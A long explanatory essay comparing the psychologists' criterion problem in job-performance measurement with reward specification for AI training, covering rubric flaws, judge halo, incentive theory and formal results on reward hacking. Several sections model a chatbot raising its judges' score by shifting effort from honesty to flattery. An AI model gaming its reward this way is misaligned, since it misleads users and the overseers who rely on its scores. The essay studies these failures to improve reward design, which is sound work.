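# The Criterion Problem in Measuring Job Performance, Compared with Specifying Rewards for AI

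## What the criterion problem is, and what it means to specify a reward

The criterion problem is the difficulty of finding a measure of job performance that captures what an employer wants from workers. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work, have struggled with it for about a century. A criterion is the measure they use to judge workers and hiring tests, such as a sales record, error count or supervisor's rating. People who train AI systems by reinforcement learning have a similar task. The system makes many attempts, each attempt earns a number called the reward, and training shifts the system's behaviour towards whatever earns higher rewards. Reward specification means deciding what the reward will measure and how to compute it.

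Suppose an online shop lets customers rate each service call from one to five stars, and averages each worker's stars over a month. A worker who waives every fee will probably score well, as will one who happens to get easy calls. A worker who rightly refuses a fraudulent refund gets one star. Many customers never rate the call, and those who do rate it within minutes, before they know whether the advice worked. The average is still somewhat informative, since rude or clueless workers will tend to get fewer stars. But it is not the same as job performance, and a manager who has only the average cannot tell how much the two differ.

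### What employers use a criterion for

Much of the research on criteria grew out of hiring tests. To find out whether a test picks good workers, a psychologist gives it to new staff, waits some months, and correlates their test scores with their average star ratings. The test is the predictor and the average rating is the criterion. A high correlation shows that the test predicts the ratings, but this helps the shop only to the extent that the ratings reflect good service. The shop can also use the average rating to decide pay and promotion, or to give workers feedback.

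How much a flaw in a performance measure matters depends on how the measure is used. Gottfredson (1991) explains this for random error in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*. Suppose the star average varies randomly from month to month. If the shop uses it only to choose between hiring tests, and has data on enough workers, the noise lowers every test's correlation with the average, but the best test still has the highest. If the shop bases bonuses on the average, it pays partly for luck. A reward in AI training is more like the bonus than the hiring study, because it shapes the behaviour it scores.

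### The ultimate criterion and four kinds of bias

In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike gave the name "ultimate criterion" to the full goal that star ratings only partly measure. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) quotes his book's definition of it as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training". It is an abstraction, and any measure an employer can use only approximates it. Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* lists eleven items for an administrative assistant, from punctuality to client relations, and acknowledges that the list is incomplete. For the customer-service worker, the ultimate criterion would include solving problems so that they stay solved, catching fraud, following privacy rules, helping colleagues, and probably much else that nobody at the shop has thought of.

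A year later, *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (Brogden and Taylor, 1950) sorted the ways a usable measure departs from the goal into four kinds. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching note from SIOP, the American professional society for the field, describes each kind in one line. The four kinds apply to the shop as follows.

- Criterion deficiency: the measure leaves out something that belongs to good performance. The stars do not register whether the worker followed the privacy rules.
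- Criterion contamination: the measure responds to something that is not part of good performance. Stars drop when the courier is late.
- Scale unit bias: equal steps on the scale do not stand for equal differences in performance. Averaging treats the step from one star to two like the step from four to five, though the lower step may only separate two sorts of angry customer.
- Criterion distortion: a combined measure gives its parts the wrong weights. The shop adds calls per hour to the score and counts speed double, although it cares more about satisfaction.

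The National Research Council, following Brogden and Taylor, regards contamination as most serious when the contaminant is correlated with the predictor. If customers give extra stars for a smooth manner whether or not the problem gets solved, a test of verbal fluency will seem to predict job performance better than it does. Late parcels that affect all workers at random only add noise to the ratings. Deficiency is likewise most serious when the measure omits a part of the job that the tests could have predicted.

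### A century of complaints

The advice to take the criterion seriously is nearly as old as employment testing. In *Procedures in employment psychology*, Bingham and Freyd (1926) advised readers to settle on a criterion before choosing tests or subjects. They described a national company that gave its salesmen a battery of tests at a series of sales conventions, planning to compare the scores with commissions earned. The investigators noticed only afterwards that territories differed too much for commissions to be a fair measure of sales ability. Branch managers and head-office executives also disagreed in their ratings of the same men. The only remaining criterion was length of service, which the company did not trust either, and the investigators gave up.

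Bingham and Freyd held that a criterion's reliability matters as much as a test's, and that raters should not know which tests are under study because they might judge the workers by those tests. They considered supervisors' estimates the least dependable criterion. If nothing better was available, they wanted the average of at least three independent judges. They reported that L. J. O'Rourke of the US Civil Service Commission had the Chicago post office weigh the first-class mail that 124 clerks sorted over six months, then added a monthly sorting examination and the foremen's ratings. Bingham and Freyd judged the combination a satisfactory measure of a mail sorter's ability, and it probably helped that a sorter's output can be weighed.

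The navy psychologist John Jenkins observed in 1946 that the literature of 1920 to 1940 held hundreds of articles on building predictors and almost none on what they were supposed to predict. The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) describes the wartime research behind this remark. The US Army's test battery for pilots predicted success in flight training very well. In a group of 1,311 men whom the Army sent to training regardless of aptitude, everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest. Jenkins's group in the Navy later asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name men they would gladly fly with and men they would not. None of the tests predicted these nominations to any marked degree.

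The episode shows that good results against one criterion do not guarantee good results against another. It does not prove that the tests were useless for combat. Only men who had passed selection and training reached the Pacific, which tends to shrink any correlation, and a comrade's nomination is itself a criterion that popularity and hearsay can influence.

Brogden and Taylor opened their 1950 article with the same complaint, that criterion construction had received little attention and less effort. In 1957 Robert Wherry said that psychologists did not know what they were doing, "but we are doing it very carefully". The amount of work, at least, has grown since then. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviewed 75 years of it and described a shift from an emphasis on "brute prediction" towards a balance of empirical and conceptual questions. It also described calls to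 validate the criteria themselves and a recognition that competing values affect what counts as performance. Psychologists still argue over which criteria to use, and the 2024 commentary *E pluribus unum* is subtitled "why criteria should be multimethod and multirater".

### From goal to construct to measure

Gottfredson's account is the most useful for the comparison with AI because she separates two decisions that the phrase "measuring performance" combines. An organization starts with a goal, which for the shop might be keeping its customers. It then adopts a theory about what kind of work serves the goal, perhaps that customers stay when workers solve their problems on the first call. Solving problems on the first call is the performance construct, an idea of good performance that has not yet been turned into a number. Finally, the organization chooses a measure, such as the stars or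 the share of customers who do not call again within a week.

Gottfredson calls how well the measure captures the construct "construct validity", and a measure can fall short of it in two ways, deficiency and contamination. Relevance is how well the construct serves the goal. The shop could measure first-call solutions perfectly and still lose customers if they care about price instead.

She thinks the criterion problem comes mainly from relevance. A psychologist can check a hiring test by waiting to see whether its scores predict the criterion, but there is usually no later outcome to check the criterion itself against, because organizations rarely have a measure of their own effectiveness that they can tie to one person's work. So they rely on judgement and theory. This makes construct validity more important, since one cannot judge whether a measure is relevant without knowing what it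 measures.

The chain also assumes that somebody knows the goal. Bingham and Freyd already noticed that some toolmakers took pride in never staying long with one firm, since moving around made them versatile, while the employer wanted competence with the tools in its own shop. Manheim (2020) makes the more general point in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that when a committee's members want incompatible things, there may be no metric that tracks what they all want.

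### How designers specify a reward

Now suppose the shop replaces the worker with a chatbot and wants to train it. The designers have roughly four ways to produce a reward, which they often combine.

The simplest way to specify a reward is to write a formula by hand, such as one point for every closed ticket minus a tenth of a point for every minute spent. The formula is transparent but clearly deficient, because closing a ticket is not the same as solving the problem.

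An automatic check uses a program to test the result. It might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run software against a set of tests, or confirm that the chatbot refunded the right order by the right amount. Such checks are usually accurate for what they cover, but they don't measure other qualities, such as courtesy. A good training result does not by itself show that the reward was good. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) trained language models on mathematics and logic tasks with accurate rewards and with deliberately poor ones. Models already suited to a task sometimes improved even with random rewards, while other models made no meaningful gain from poor rewards.

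For most conversation no such check exists, and designers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people would find an output. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes the standard procedure. Annotators see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model assigns each response a score, r, and under the usual assumption (the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952) the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

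P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. The score then becomes the chatbot's reward. The shop would be doing the same if it replaced its customers' star ratings with a program's guess at the ratings they would have given, which adds a link to Gottfredson's chain.

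Both of her questions apply to reward models. A reward model may learn rater preferences that have little to do with quality. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, raises the possibility that people simply like longer answers. A reward model that matches the raters well may also be a poor guide for training. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites research in which a reward model's high accuracy on comparisons like those in its training data did not ensure good behaviour in the system trained on its scores.

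A rubric is a written list of points on which a person or a model scores an output. AI researchers call each point a "criterion", which invites confusion with the psychologists' word, so "rubric item" is the safer term. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) requires that a judge be able to answer yes, part or no to each item without further explanation, and that no two items punish the same error. Punishing an error twice would be distortion in Brogden and Taylor's terms. *RubricCraft* (2026) calls a rubric incomplete if attempts differ materially in some respect that no item covers, which matches Brogden and Taylor's deficiency almost exactly. It calls an item unfair if attempts that satisfy the task's stated intent fail it anyway. Unfairness overlaps with their contamination but is narrower, since a contaminant can also raise a score.

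### The correspondence, and who has drawn it

| At work | In AI training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate criterion | What the designers want from the system | A job usually has a history of people doing it; a new system may have none |
| Performance construct | The designers' description of good output | With a hand-written formula, nobody may have written one down |
| Criterion | Reward | A criterion may only record performance; a reward always changes it |
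| Rater | Human or AI judge | A supervisor may know a worker for years; a judge may see one pair of answers |
| Worker | Policy, the rule by which the trained system chooses what to do | The worker has a goal of their own before anyone measures anything |

Several groups have drawn parts of this comparison. Some draw on economics. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats the designer and the AI system as an employer and a worker with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Others apply the theory of testing. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023) makes the general case for doing so, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines whether AI evaluation scores predict performance in real use. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model of test questions to identify the rubric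 items that give a judge the most information. Training with half the items, chosen this way, gave results within 0.1 points of those from the full rubric. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs* applies ideas in the other direction, offering managers strategies from machine learning.

No work seems to connect the criterion problem with reward specification by name; searches of preprints, the web and research forums found none. The closest work studies AI judges as raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares their severity and halo effect, the tendency to let one impression influence every rating, with those of trained human essay markers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) takes the idea of halo directly from research on performance appraisal. In its experiment, a language model assessed business models, and adding one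 sentence claiming that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed one of them shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

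## Checking a measure for gaps, contaminants and wrong weights

Suppose the online shop wants to compare many versions of its chatbot, and good performance has two equal parts, correct answers (C) and honesty about uncertainty (H). The judges recognise correct answers, but they cannot tell when the chatbot is bluffing, and they like flattery (F). True performance is C + H, while the judges' score is C + F. Suppose also that C, H and F vary independently across versions, each with a variance of 1.

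The correlation between two quantities is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Only C appears in both sums, so the covariance is 1. Each sum has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The correlation between the score and true performance is therefore 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.50. The same calculation gives the effect of each repair.

| Score | Covariance with C + H | Variance of the score | Correlation with C + H |
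|---|---|---|---|
| C + F (original) | 1 | 2 | 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.50 |
| C (flattery removed) | 1 | 1 | 1 / √(1 × 2) = 0.71 |
| C + H + F (honesty added, flattery kept) | 2 | 3 | 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82 |
| C + H (both repairs) | 2 | 2 | 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1.00 |

Adding honesty helps more than removing flattery, but only because correctness, honesty and flattery vary equally. If flattery had a variance of 4, the original score would correlate 0.32 with true performance. Removing flattery would still raise this to 0.71, but adding honesty would raise it only to 0.58. Wrong weights lower the correlation less in this example. A score of 3C + H, which gives correctness three times its proper weight, still correlates 0.89 with true performance.

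The shop can't tell from the correlation which fault lowered it. C alone correlates 0.71 with true performance, and so does C + H + F if flattery has a variance of 2. In practice the shop has no measure of true performance, so it can only compare imperfect measures with each other.

### The military's comparison of measures

The US military did this on a large scale in the 1980s, in its Job Performance Measurement Project. The armed services had usually checked their enlistment test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, against training grades, which came mostly from written tests. They wanted to know how well the test predicted performance on the job. Gottfredson counts at least 16 types of performance measure in the project. Seven concerned specific tasks, and included work samples and computer simulations. The other nine were ratings by supervisors, peers and the workers themselves,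 with each group rating sets of tasks, kinds of behaviour and overall effectiveness.

The services used hands-on tests, in which people carried out actual job tasks, as the benchmark for cheaper measures. The National Research Council reports these correlations with the hands-on scores:

| Measure | Jobs | Correlation with hands-on test |
|---|---|---|
| Written test of job knowledge | 15 Army, Marine Corps and Navy jobs | .35 to .61 |
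| Interview about how to do the tasks | 3 Air Force jobs | .54 to .81 |
| Ratings of job performance | 9 Army jobs | .18 to .28 |
| Ratings of job performance | Navy and Air Force jobs | .09 to .45 |

Random error explains part of the shortfall. For machinist's mates in Navy engine rooms, the written test correlated .43 with the hands-on test. The hands-on test had a reliability of .72, and the Council assumed .85 for the written one. Dividing .43 by √(.72 × .85) gives .55, the estimated correlation if neither test had random error. That is still far below 1, so the two tests probably measure partly different things.

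The low correlation between ratings and hands-on tests in the Army figures is as much evidence against the tests as against the ratings. The Council thinks ratings are a poor substitute for hands-on tests, because raters tend to give one global judgement however detailed the form, and personal liking influences them. But other Army results suggested that ratings may capture effort, leadership and discipline, while a hands-on test shows what someone can do when an examiner is watching. A mechanic who can repair a truck perfectly but skips inspections on ordinary days will pass the test and get a poor rating, and both results may be accurate. Even a perfect measure of skill and a perfect measure of effort would have zero correlation if skill and effort were unrelated.

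The hands-on tests also had faults, since they covered only some of each job's tasks and some scores were unstable. When Marine riflemen repeated their tests, the two sets of scores correlated .73 for land navigation but only .25 for hand grenades. The services had to decide how much a job depends on skill and how much on effort before they could say which measure was wrong.

### When contamination changes the choice of test

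Brogden and Taylor worried most about contaminants that correlate with the predictors, and an example with two hiring tests shows why. Suppose test A correlates .50 with true performance and test B correlates .30. If the employer's criterion is true performance plus luck with equal variance, the criterion's variance doubles and both correlations shrink by a factor of √2, to .35 and .21, so test A is still the better predictor.

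Now suppose the contaminant is skill at written tests instead of luck, and that this skill is unrelated to true performance and to test A but correlates .60 with test B. Test A still correlates .35 with the criterion, but test B now correlates (.30 + .60) / √2 = .64 with it. The employer therefore picks the worse test, and collecting more data would only increase the employer's confidence in that choice.

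The military had to worry about this because its aptitude battery was a written test, and a written test of job knowledge also rewards vocabulary and reading. The National Research Council warned that the two were "similarly contaminated" and that their correlation might be spurious. Army data are consistent with that warning. In all nine jobs, written tests of what soldiers had learned in training correlated more strongly with written tests of job knowledge than with hands-on performance. For tank crewmen, the correlations were .64 and .23. The shared format cannot be the whole explanation, since both written tests also measure knowledge. Gottfredson warns that a service that checks its entrance test against academic criteria may waste talent by turning away people who would do the job well.

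In AI, a judge model or a detector may be tested against a criterion such as a set of labels or another model's verdicts. If both respond to the same irrelevant feature, they agree more than they should. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured this effect with language models that are now old. They gave 110 people a life-history interview and then a diagnostic interview about symptoms of depression. The criterion was the number of symptoms recorded in the diagnostic interview. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated .90 with this count when it read the diagnostic transcript, and .57 when it read the life-history transcript.

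The participants had also filled in a separate depression questionnaire. The estimates from the two transcripts correlated .53 and .55 with it, so the diagnostic transcript's large advantage had come from using the same conversation for the prediction and the criterion. The diagnostic count itself correlated only .58 with the questionnaire.

Language models can share biases even when they haven't read the same transcript, because they learn from similar text. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings as its main criterion for this reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge made errors in the same places. Xiao (2026) shows in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* that a detector can rank outputs perfectly against labels based on surface wording, yet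 rank them exactly backwards on the behaviour that matters.

Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made AI judges agree more with each other but not with humans. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 of them gave no agreement statistic corrected for chance. The correction matters because two judges who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time.

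### Weights on paper and weights in effect

The Marine Corps tested riflemen on 15 hands-on tasks and combined the results into one total:

Total = .60 × core infantry tasks + .25 × live rifle fire + .15 × supplementary tasks.

The core score weighted 12 tasks by how much experts on the job judged each one mattered, and land navigation tied for the highest weight. The choice of weights affects which recruits look promising, because the aptitude score the Marines used to assign people to infantry jobs correlated .51 with land navigation and only .13 with live fire.

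Suppose a simplified total includes just these two tasks, which are uncorrelated and vary equally. If navigation gets 80% of the weight, the aptitude score correlates (.8 × .51 + .2 × .13) / √(.8² + .2²) = .53 with the total. If live fire gets 80%, the correlation falls to .25. Recruits with high aptitude scores look like much better prospects under the first weighting, while the Marines would have more reason to look for a shooting test under the second. The right weighting depends on what the Marines need riflemen to do, so no statistic can settle it.

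Even agreed weights may not work as intended, because a part that varies more has more influence on the total. Suppose the shop adds uncorrelated scores for accuracy and courtesy with equal weights, and their standard deviations are 10 points and 2 points. Their variances are 100 and 4, so accuracy supplies 100/104, or 96%, of the variance of the total. The total correlates .98 with accuracy and .20 with courtesy, so the shop ranks its chatbots almost entirely by accuracy despite the equal weights. Dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding them would give them equal influence. If the parts were correlated, their influence would also depend on the correlation.

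Rubrics have the same problem. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* points out that an item's assigned points reflect how much it should count, not how well it separates the current attempts. If a share p of attempts pass a pass-or-fail item, its variance is p(1 − p). When half the attempts pass one item and 98% pass another, the variances are .25 and .02. With equal points and independent results, the harder item accounts for 93% of the variance in the total score. These effective weights change during training, as the system learns to pass some items before others.

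An item that every attempt passes has no effect on the ranking. *RubricCraft* calls such an item non-discriminating but advises against deleting it automatically. It may be a safety requirement that every attempt happened to meet, and the designers would still want to catch a later attempt that fails it.

### Whether judge scores predict sales

Designers who have a later outcome can check weights against it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, did this at a Chinese matchmaking company whose customers are parents seeking partners for their adult children. They took 60 sales conversations held by human staff, 25 of which had led to a verified payment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

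The overall score had a rank correlation of .272 with payment. Of the seven qualities tested, finding out what the customer needed had a correlation of .368 and good pacing .354, and both remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Remembering earlier parts of the conversation had a correlation of .018. Weighting all seven qualities equally gave a correlation of .230, while a weighting that put 40% on pacing and nothing on memory gave .351.

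The study is small, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the best single qualities really predict better than the overall score. The new weights came from a pilot with 14 conversations, but the comparison of weightings used the same 60 conversations as the main analysis, so .351 may be somewhat too high. The pilot mixed human and AI sellers. The AI conversations scored slightly higher on average although none led to a sale, which made it look as if higher quality went with fewer sales. Among human sellers alone, higher scores went with more sales.

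Payment is also a questionable final goal, because a seller who pushes an anxious parent into an unsuitable contract still gets the sale. Weights fitted to payment would suit a company that only wants revenue this month, but could be quite wrong for one that wants good matches or loyal customers.

### Overlapping rubric items and halo

A rubric with five items may measure fewer than five different things. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave 70 consulting tasks to three AI agents that search for information and write reports. Former management consultants scored the 210 responses from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format. An expert had reviewed the rubric to make the five criteria distinct.

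The five criteria still overlapped a good deal. Their correlations ranged from .45 (data integrity and format) to .74 (data integrity and execution) and averaged about .60. Asthana and colleagues infer that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities, though they had not yet tested this with a factor analysis. If every pair of criteria correlated at exactly .60, a single common component would account for (1 + 4 × .60) / 5 = 68% of their total variance. Averaging the criteria would then count this shared component several times, and whatever is specific to format or relevance would have little influence on the score.

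One possible reason is halo, which Edward Thorndike, Robert's father, described in 1920. A consultant who dislikes a report's layout may mark down its analysis as well. But the qualities may also be correlated in reality, because an agent that misreads a figure will probably get the calculation wrong too. The benchmark cannot separate these explanations because one consultant gave all five scores for each response. If a different consultant had scored each criterion, lower correlations would have pointed to halo.

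*LLM Judges as Raters* shows how hard it is to compare AI judges with human raters. Twelve AI judges scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Their scores for different aspects of the Portuguese essays correlated at .48 to .79. Trained human raters' scores for English essays correlated at .54 to .74, close to what the consultants produced. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so these correlations do not establish halo in either group. The study therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, rater severity and the difficulty of each aspect, then examined the remaining correlations.

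A first comparison suggested that the judges had more halo than the humans, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the humans English ones. When both groups scored the same English essays, the judges had less halo. On one set the median judge had a remaining correlation of .19, against .36 and .47 for the two human raters. On another it was .37, against .53 and .59. The study leaves the question unresolved because the estimates for the same human raters changed greatly with the way the model was fitted. The result was clearer in a separate test on cheaper judges, where asking for each aspect in a separate request cut the median from .31 to .16.

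The same study found large differences in harshness between judges, which correlations don't show because adding or subtracting a constant leaves them unchanged. All twelve judges correlated between .47 and .56 with the human scores on the Portuguese essays, but the harshest gave 219 points less on average than the most lenient, on a scale of 1,000. A judge's harshness does little harm if the same judge ranks all the chatbots, but it matters if the shop sets a pass mark or replaces the judge. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points.

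### Finding what a rubric leaves out

One easy check is to score something that should get no credit. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a benchmark for AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Another check is to compare a list of what matters with what the tests contain. The same paper cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities covered by the EU's AI Act. Most of the relevant questions were about a model's tendency to make things up, and none were about evading human oversight.

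A list only helps with omissions that somebody has already thought of. RubricCraft looks for others by comparing several attempts at the same task. In its example, a user asks for a column of totals in one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. One attempt enters formulas and another pastes in the correct numbers. The rubric checks only the numbers, so both get full marks, but only the formulas will update when the data change. A third attempt restyles a heading on another sheet. The rubric does not define whether this counts as a change, so the verdict depends on the judge. RubricCraft calls a rubric item like this non-checkable.

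In a test on 259 spreadsheet tasks, three AI models produced 312 outputs that got fewer than 80% of the required cells right. Rubrics written from the task and the original workbook passed 42.6% of these wrong outputs, while RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5%. The comparison somewhat favours RubricCraft because its rubric writer could also see how the reference solution differed from the original workbook.

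Some reference solutions also contained errors. AI reviewers audited 19 rubric repairs that were prompted by comparing attempts from three model families, and they found an error in the reference solution on 11 of the 19 tasks. They judged 11 of the repairs to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. Some of the harmful repairs had changed the rubric to accept a mistake that all three models made.

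## What happens when people or models are rewarded on the measure

A measure of job performance may work well in a study and then get worse once an employer relies on it. Gottfredson uses the term "susceptibility to compromise" for how easily extended use can damage a measure's reliability or validity. Some of the damage comes from the people who do the measuring, as when supervisors grow careless or lenient, or examiners stop enforcing time limits. Workers can also damage the measure by learning the questions in advance or by behaving differently because they know someone is watching.

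The risk is greatest when scores have consequences. Workers and supervisors have little reason to care about a rating collected for research, but when the same rating decides a raise, both have a reason to care and may game it. Gottfredson cites a 1983 finding by Bartlett that scores on the same performance measure, taken once for research and again for appraisal, were sometimes uncorrelated. She does not say how often this happened or why. Perhaps supervisors gave nearly everyone top marks when pay was at stake, which would leave too little variation for the scores to correlate. Workers may also have changed what they did. Whatever the reason, an employer whose research and appraisal scores were uncorrelated could not rely on the validity it had found in the research study.

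Random error in the measure barely affects the choice between hiring tests, because it weakens every test's correlation by the same proportion. But it does harm when pay depends on the score. Suppose luck accounts for half the variance in the online shop's star averages. A worker who scores 10 points above average is then typically only 5 points better in true performance, and the rest of the lead is luck. Colleagues who worked equally well will probably resent a bonus based on that lead.

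### Rewarding one task and hoping for another

A perfectly reliable measure can still reward the wrong thing. In his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr included the example of American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War, a soldier who wanted to go home had to help win the war, because he served until it ended. In Vietnam, he went home after a fixed tour whether or not the army was winning. The army hoped he would fight but rewarded him for surviving his tour, and Kerr thought this helped explain why some soldiers avoided combat. The two wars differed in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates his argument but is weak evidence for it.

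Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled the problem mathematically. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also stop encouraging what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Incentive pay therefore affects how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

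Suppose an employer can measure one task perfectly and another not at all, and wants the worker to do some of both. In this model, the best commission for each unit of effort on the measured task is

commission = B₁ − B₂ × d.

B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of an extra unit on the unmeasured task. The last term, d, is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one.

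For example, an extra hour of closing tickets might be worth $30 to the shop and an extra hour of checking for fraud $40. If each added hour on tickets takes half an hour from fraud checks, the best commission is 30 − 40 × 0.5 = $10 an hour. If it takes 48 minutes, the best commission is 30 − 40 × 0.8 = −$2 an hour, so the shop should discourage closing tickets even though it values closed tickets. If an added hour on tickets instead increases the time spent on fraud checks, the commission should exceed $30. When the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the commission should be closer to zero.

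In some cases the best contract has no incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can tell whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure care or courtesy. If the job is worthless without care, a fixed fee works better than a bonus for punctuality, which would draw all the builder's attention to speed. This holds only if the builder will do some careful work without a bonus.

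Pay in fast-food chains fits the theory. Franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A manager on commission might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company. But chains may have other reasons for paying managers a salary.

### How training can turn a useful score into a harmful one

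The same thing can happen to the shop's chatbot. As before, true performance is correctness plus honesty, while the judges' score is correctness plus flattery. Suppose the chatbot has 12 units of effort to divide among correctness, honesty and flattery, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so each further unit brings a smaller improvement.

| Effort on correctness, honesty, flattery | Judges' score | True performance |
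|---|---|---|
| 0, 12, 0 | 0 | 3.46 |
| 2, 8, 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 6, 0, 6 | 4.90 | 2.45 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 2.45 | 4.90 |

With an equal split, the score and true performance are both 4. Maximizing the score means moving all the effort spent on honesty to the other two qualities. This raises the score to 4.90 but lowers true performance to 2.45, half of what the chatbot could achieve with the division in the last row.

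If training starts from the first row and moves effort from honesty equally to the other two, true performance rises to 4.24 and then declines, while the score keeps rising. A designer who checks the chatbot only early in training would conclude that the reward works.

In a hiring study, flattery would matter little if it were unrelated to the tests being compared, because it would only add noise. When flattery raises a chatbot's reward, it is harmful because the chatbot can produce it. Brogden and Taylor asked whether a contaminant correlates with the predictor, but a reward designer also needs to ask whether the system can increase the contaminant by changing its behaviour.

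A correlation measured before training is not enough to answer that question. If the score counted the courier's punctuality instead of flattery, and punctuality varied as much as flattery did, the score would have the same correlation of 0.50 with true performance across existing versions of the chatbot. But the chatbot cannot affect punctuality, so maximizing the new score would put all 12 units into correctness and give true performance of √12 = 3.46 instead of 2.45. The loss differs because it depends on what the chatbot can change and how easily, whereas the correlation depends on how the versions happened to differ before training.

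### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how bad such losses can get when a system has limited resources and its reward covers only some of the things people value. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommender care equally about advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and community well-being, but the reward covers only the first two. Total value rises for a while, then falls below its starting level. The same happens if the reward covers any other two of the four.

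Their theorem gives conditions under which total value eventually falls below any given level. The system must keep increasing the reward until it reaches its maximum. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or not worthwhile. At least one quality omitted from the reward must also be able to fall low enough.

The shop example does not meet the last condition because honesty cannot fall below zero, so true performance never drops below 2.45. If the chatbot could do worse than neglect honesty, for instance by inventing refund promises that the shop had to keep, the loss could be much larger. Designers also usually stop training before the reward reaches its maximum, so the theorem describes where training leads if nobody stops it.

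*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) asks when a flawed reward is completely safe. It calls a reward hackable if one way of behaving can earn more reward than another but have lower true performance. Suppose someone wants a robot to clean the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and values each room equally. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. A reward for the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not.

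This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen gets twice as much cleaning done as cleaning the attic half the time, but it earns nothing, while the attic plan earns an average reward of 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can use any random mixture of actions, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank all behaviour exactly as true performance does and those that give all behaviour the same score. This result applies to language models because they normally choose their words partly at random.

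This result is less alarming than it may seem, because a reward counts as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only about behaviour that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable reward often does not lead to hacking.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* treats a trained system's behaviour as a compromise between the reward and what the system's designers want. The weight on the reward is λ, a number between 0 and 1. A quality that the reward omits keeps only 1 − λ of the weight the designers would give it, so the system puts too little effort into it.

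The shop example shows how much the size of the problem can vary. Suppose the reward covers correctness but not honesty, and there is no flattery. If λ is 0.5, the chatbot spends 9.6 units on correctness and 2.4 on honesty, and true performance is 4.65, only 5% below the best possible 4.90. If λ is 0.9, true performance is 3.79, which is 23% below the best possible. The proof applies to both cases, so it shows that some distortion is inevitable but not that it is serious.

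Some of the paper's assumptions are easy to accept, such as that good work has several aspects and that computing power is finite. Its assumption that effort on one quality comes at the expense of another is less clearly true. Careful reasoning may make a chatbot both more accurate and more honest, and the paper grants that such links would weaken the effect. The paper also assumes that the system acts as if it were maximizing one consistent objective. It proposes a test of this assumption but does not run it.

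The proof also requires that the reward either measures a quality separately or omits it. But a single score can combine qualities. The sum of correctness and honesty is one number, and maximizing it gives the best possible result. This is a counterexample to the paper's argument that a single overall score leaves most aspects of quality uncontrolled because it is only one number. The problem comes from what a score omits or adds, not necessarily from combining everything into one number.

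The model also cannot represent something like flattery, because every quality in it has positive value. In the model, sycophancy comes from giving user satisfaction too much weight, which Brogden and Taylor would call distortion.

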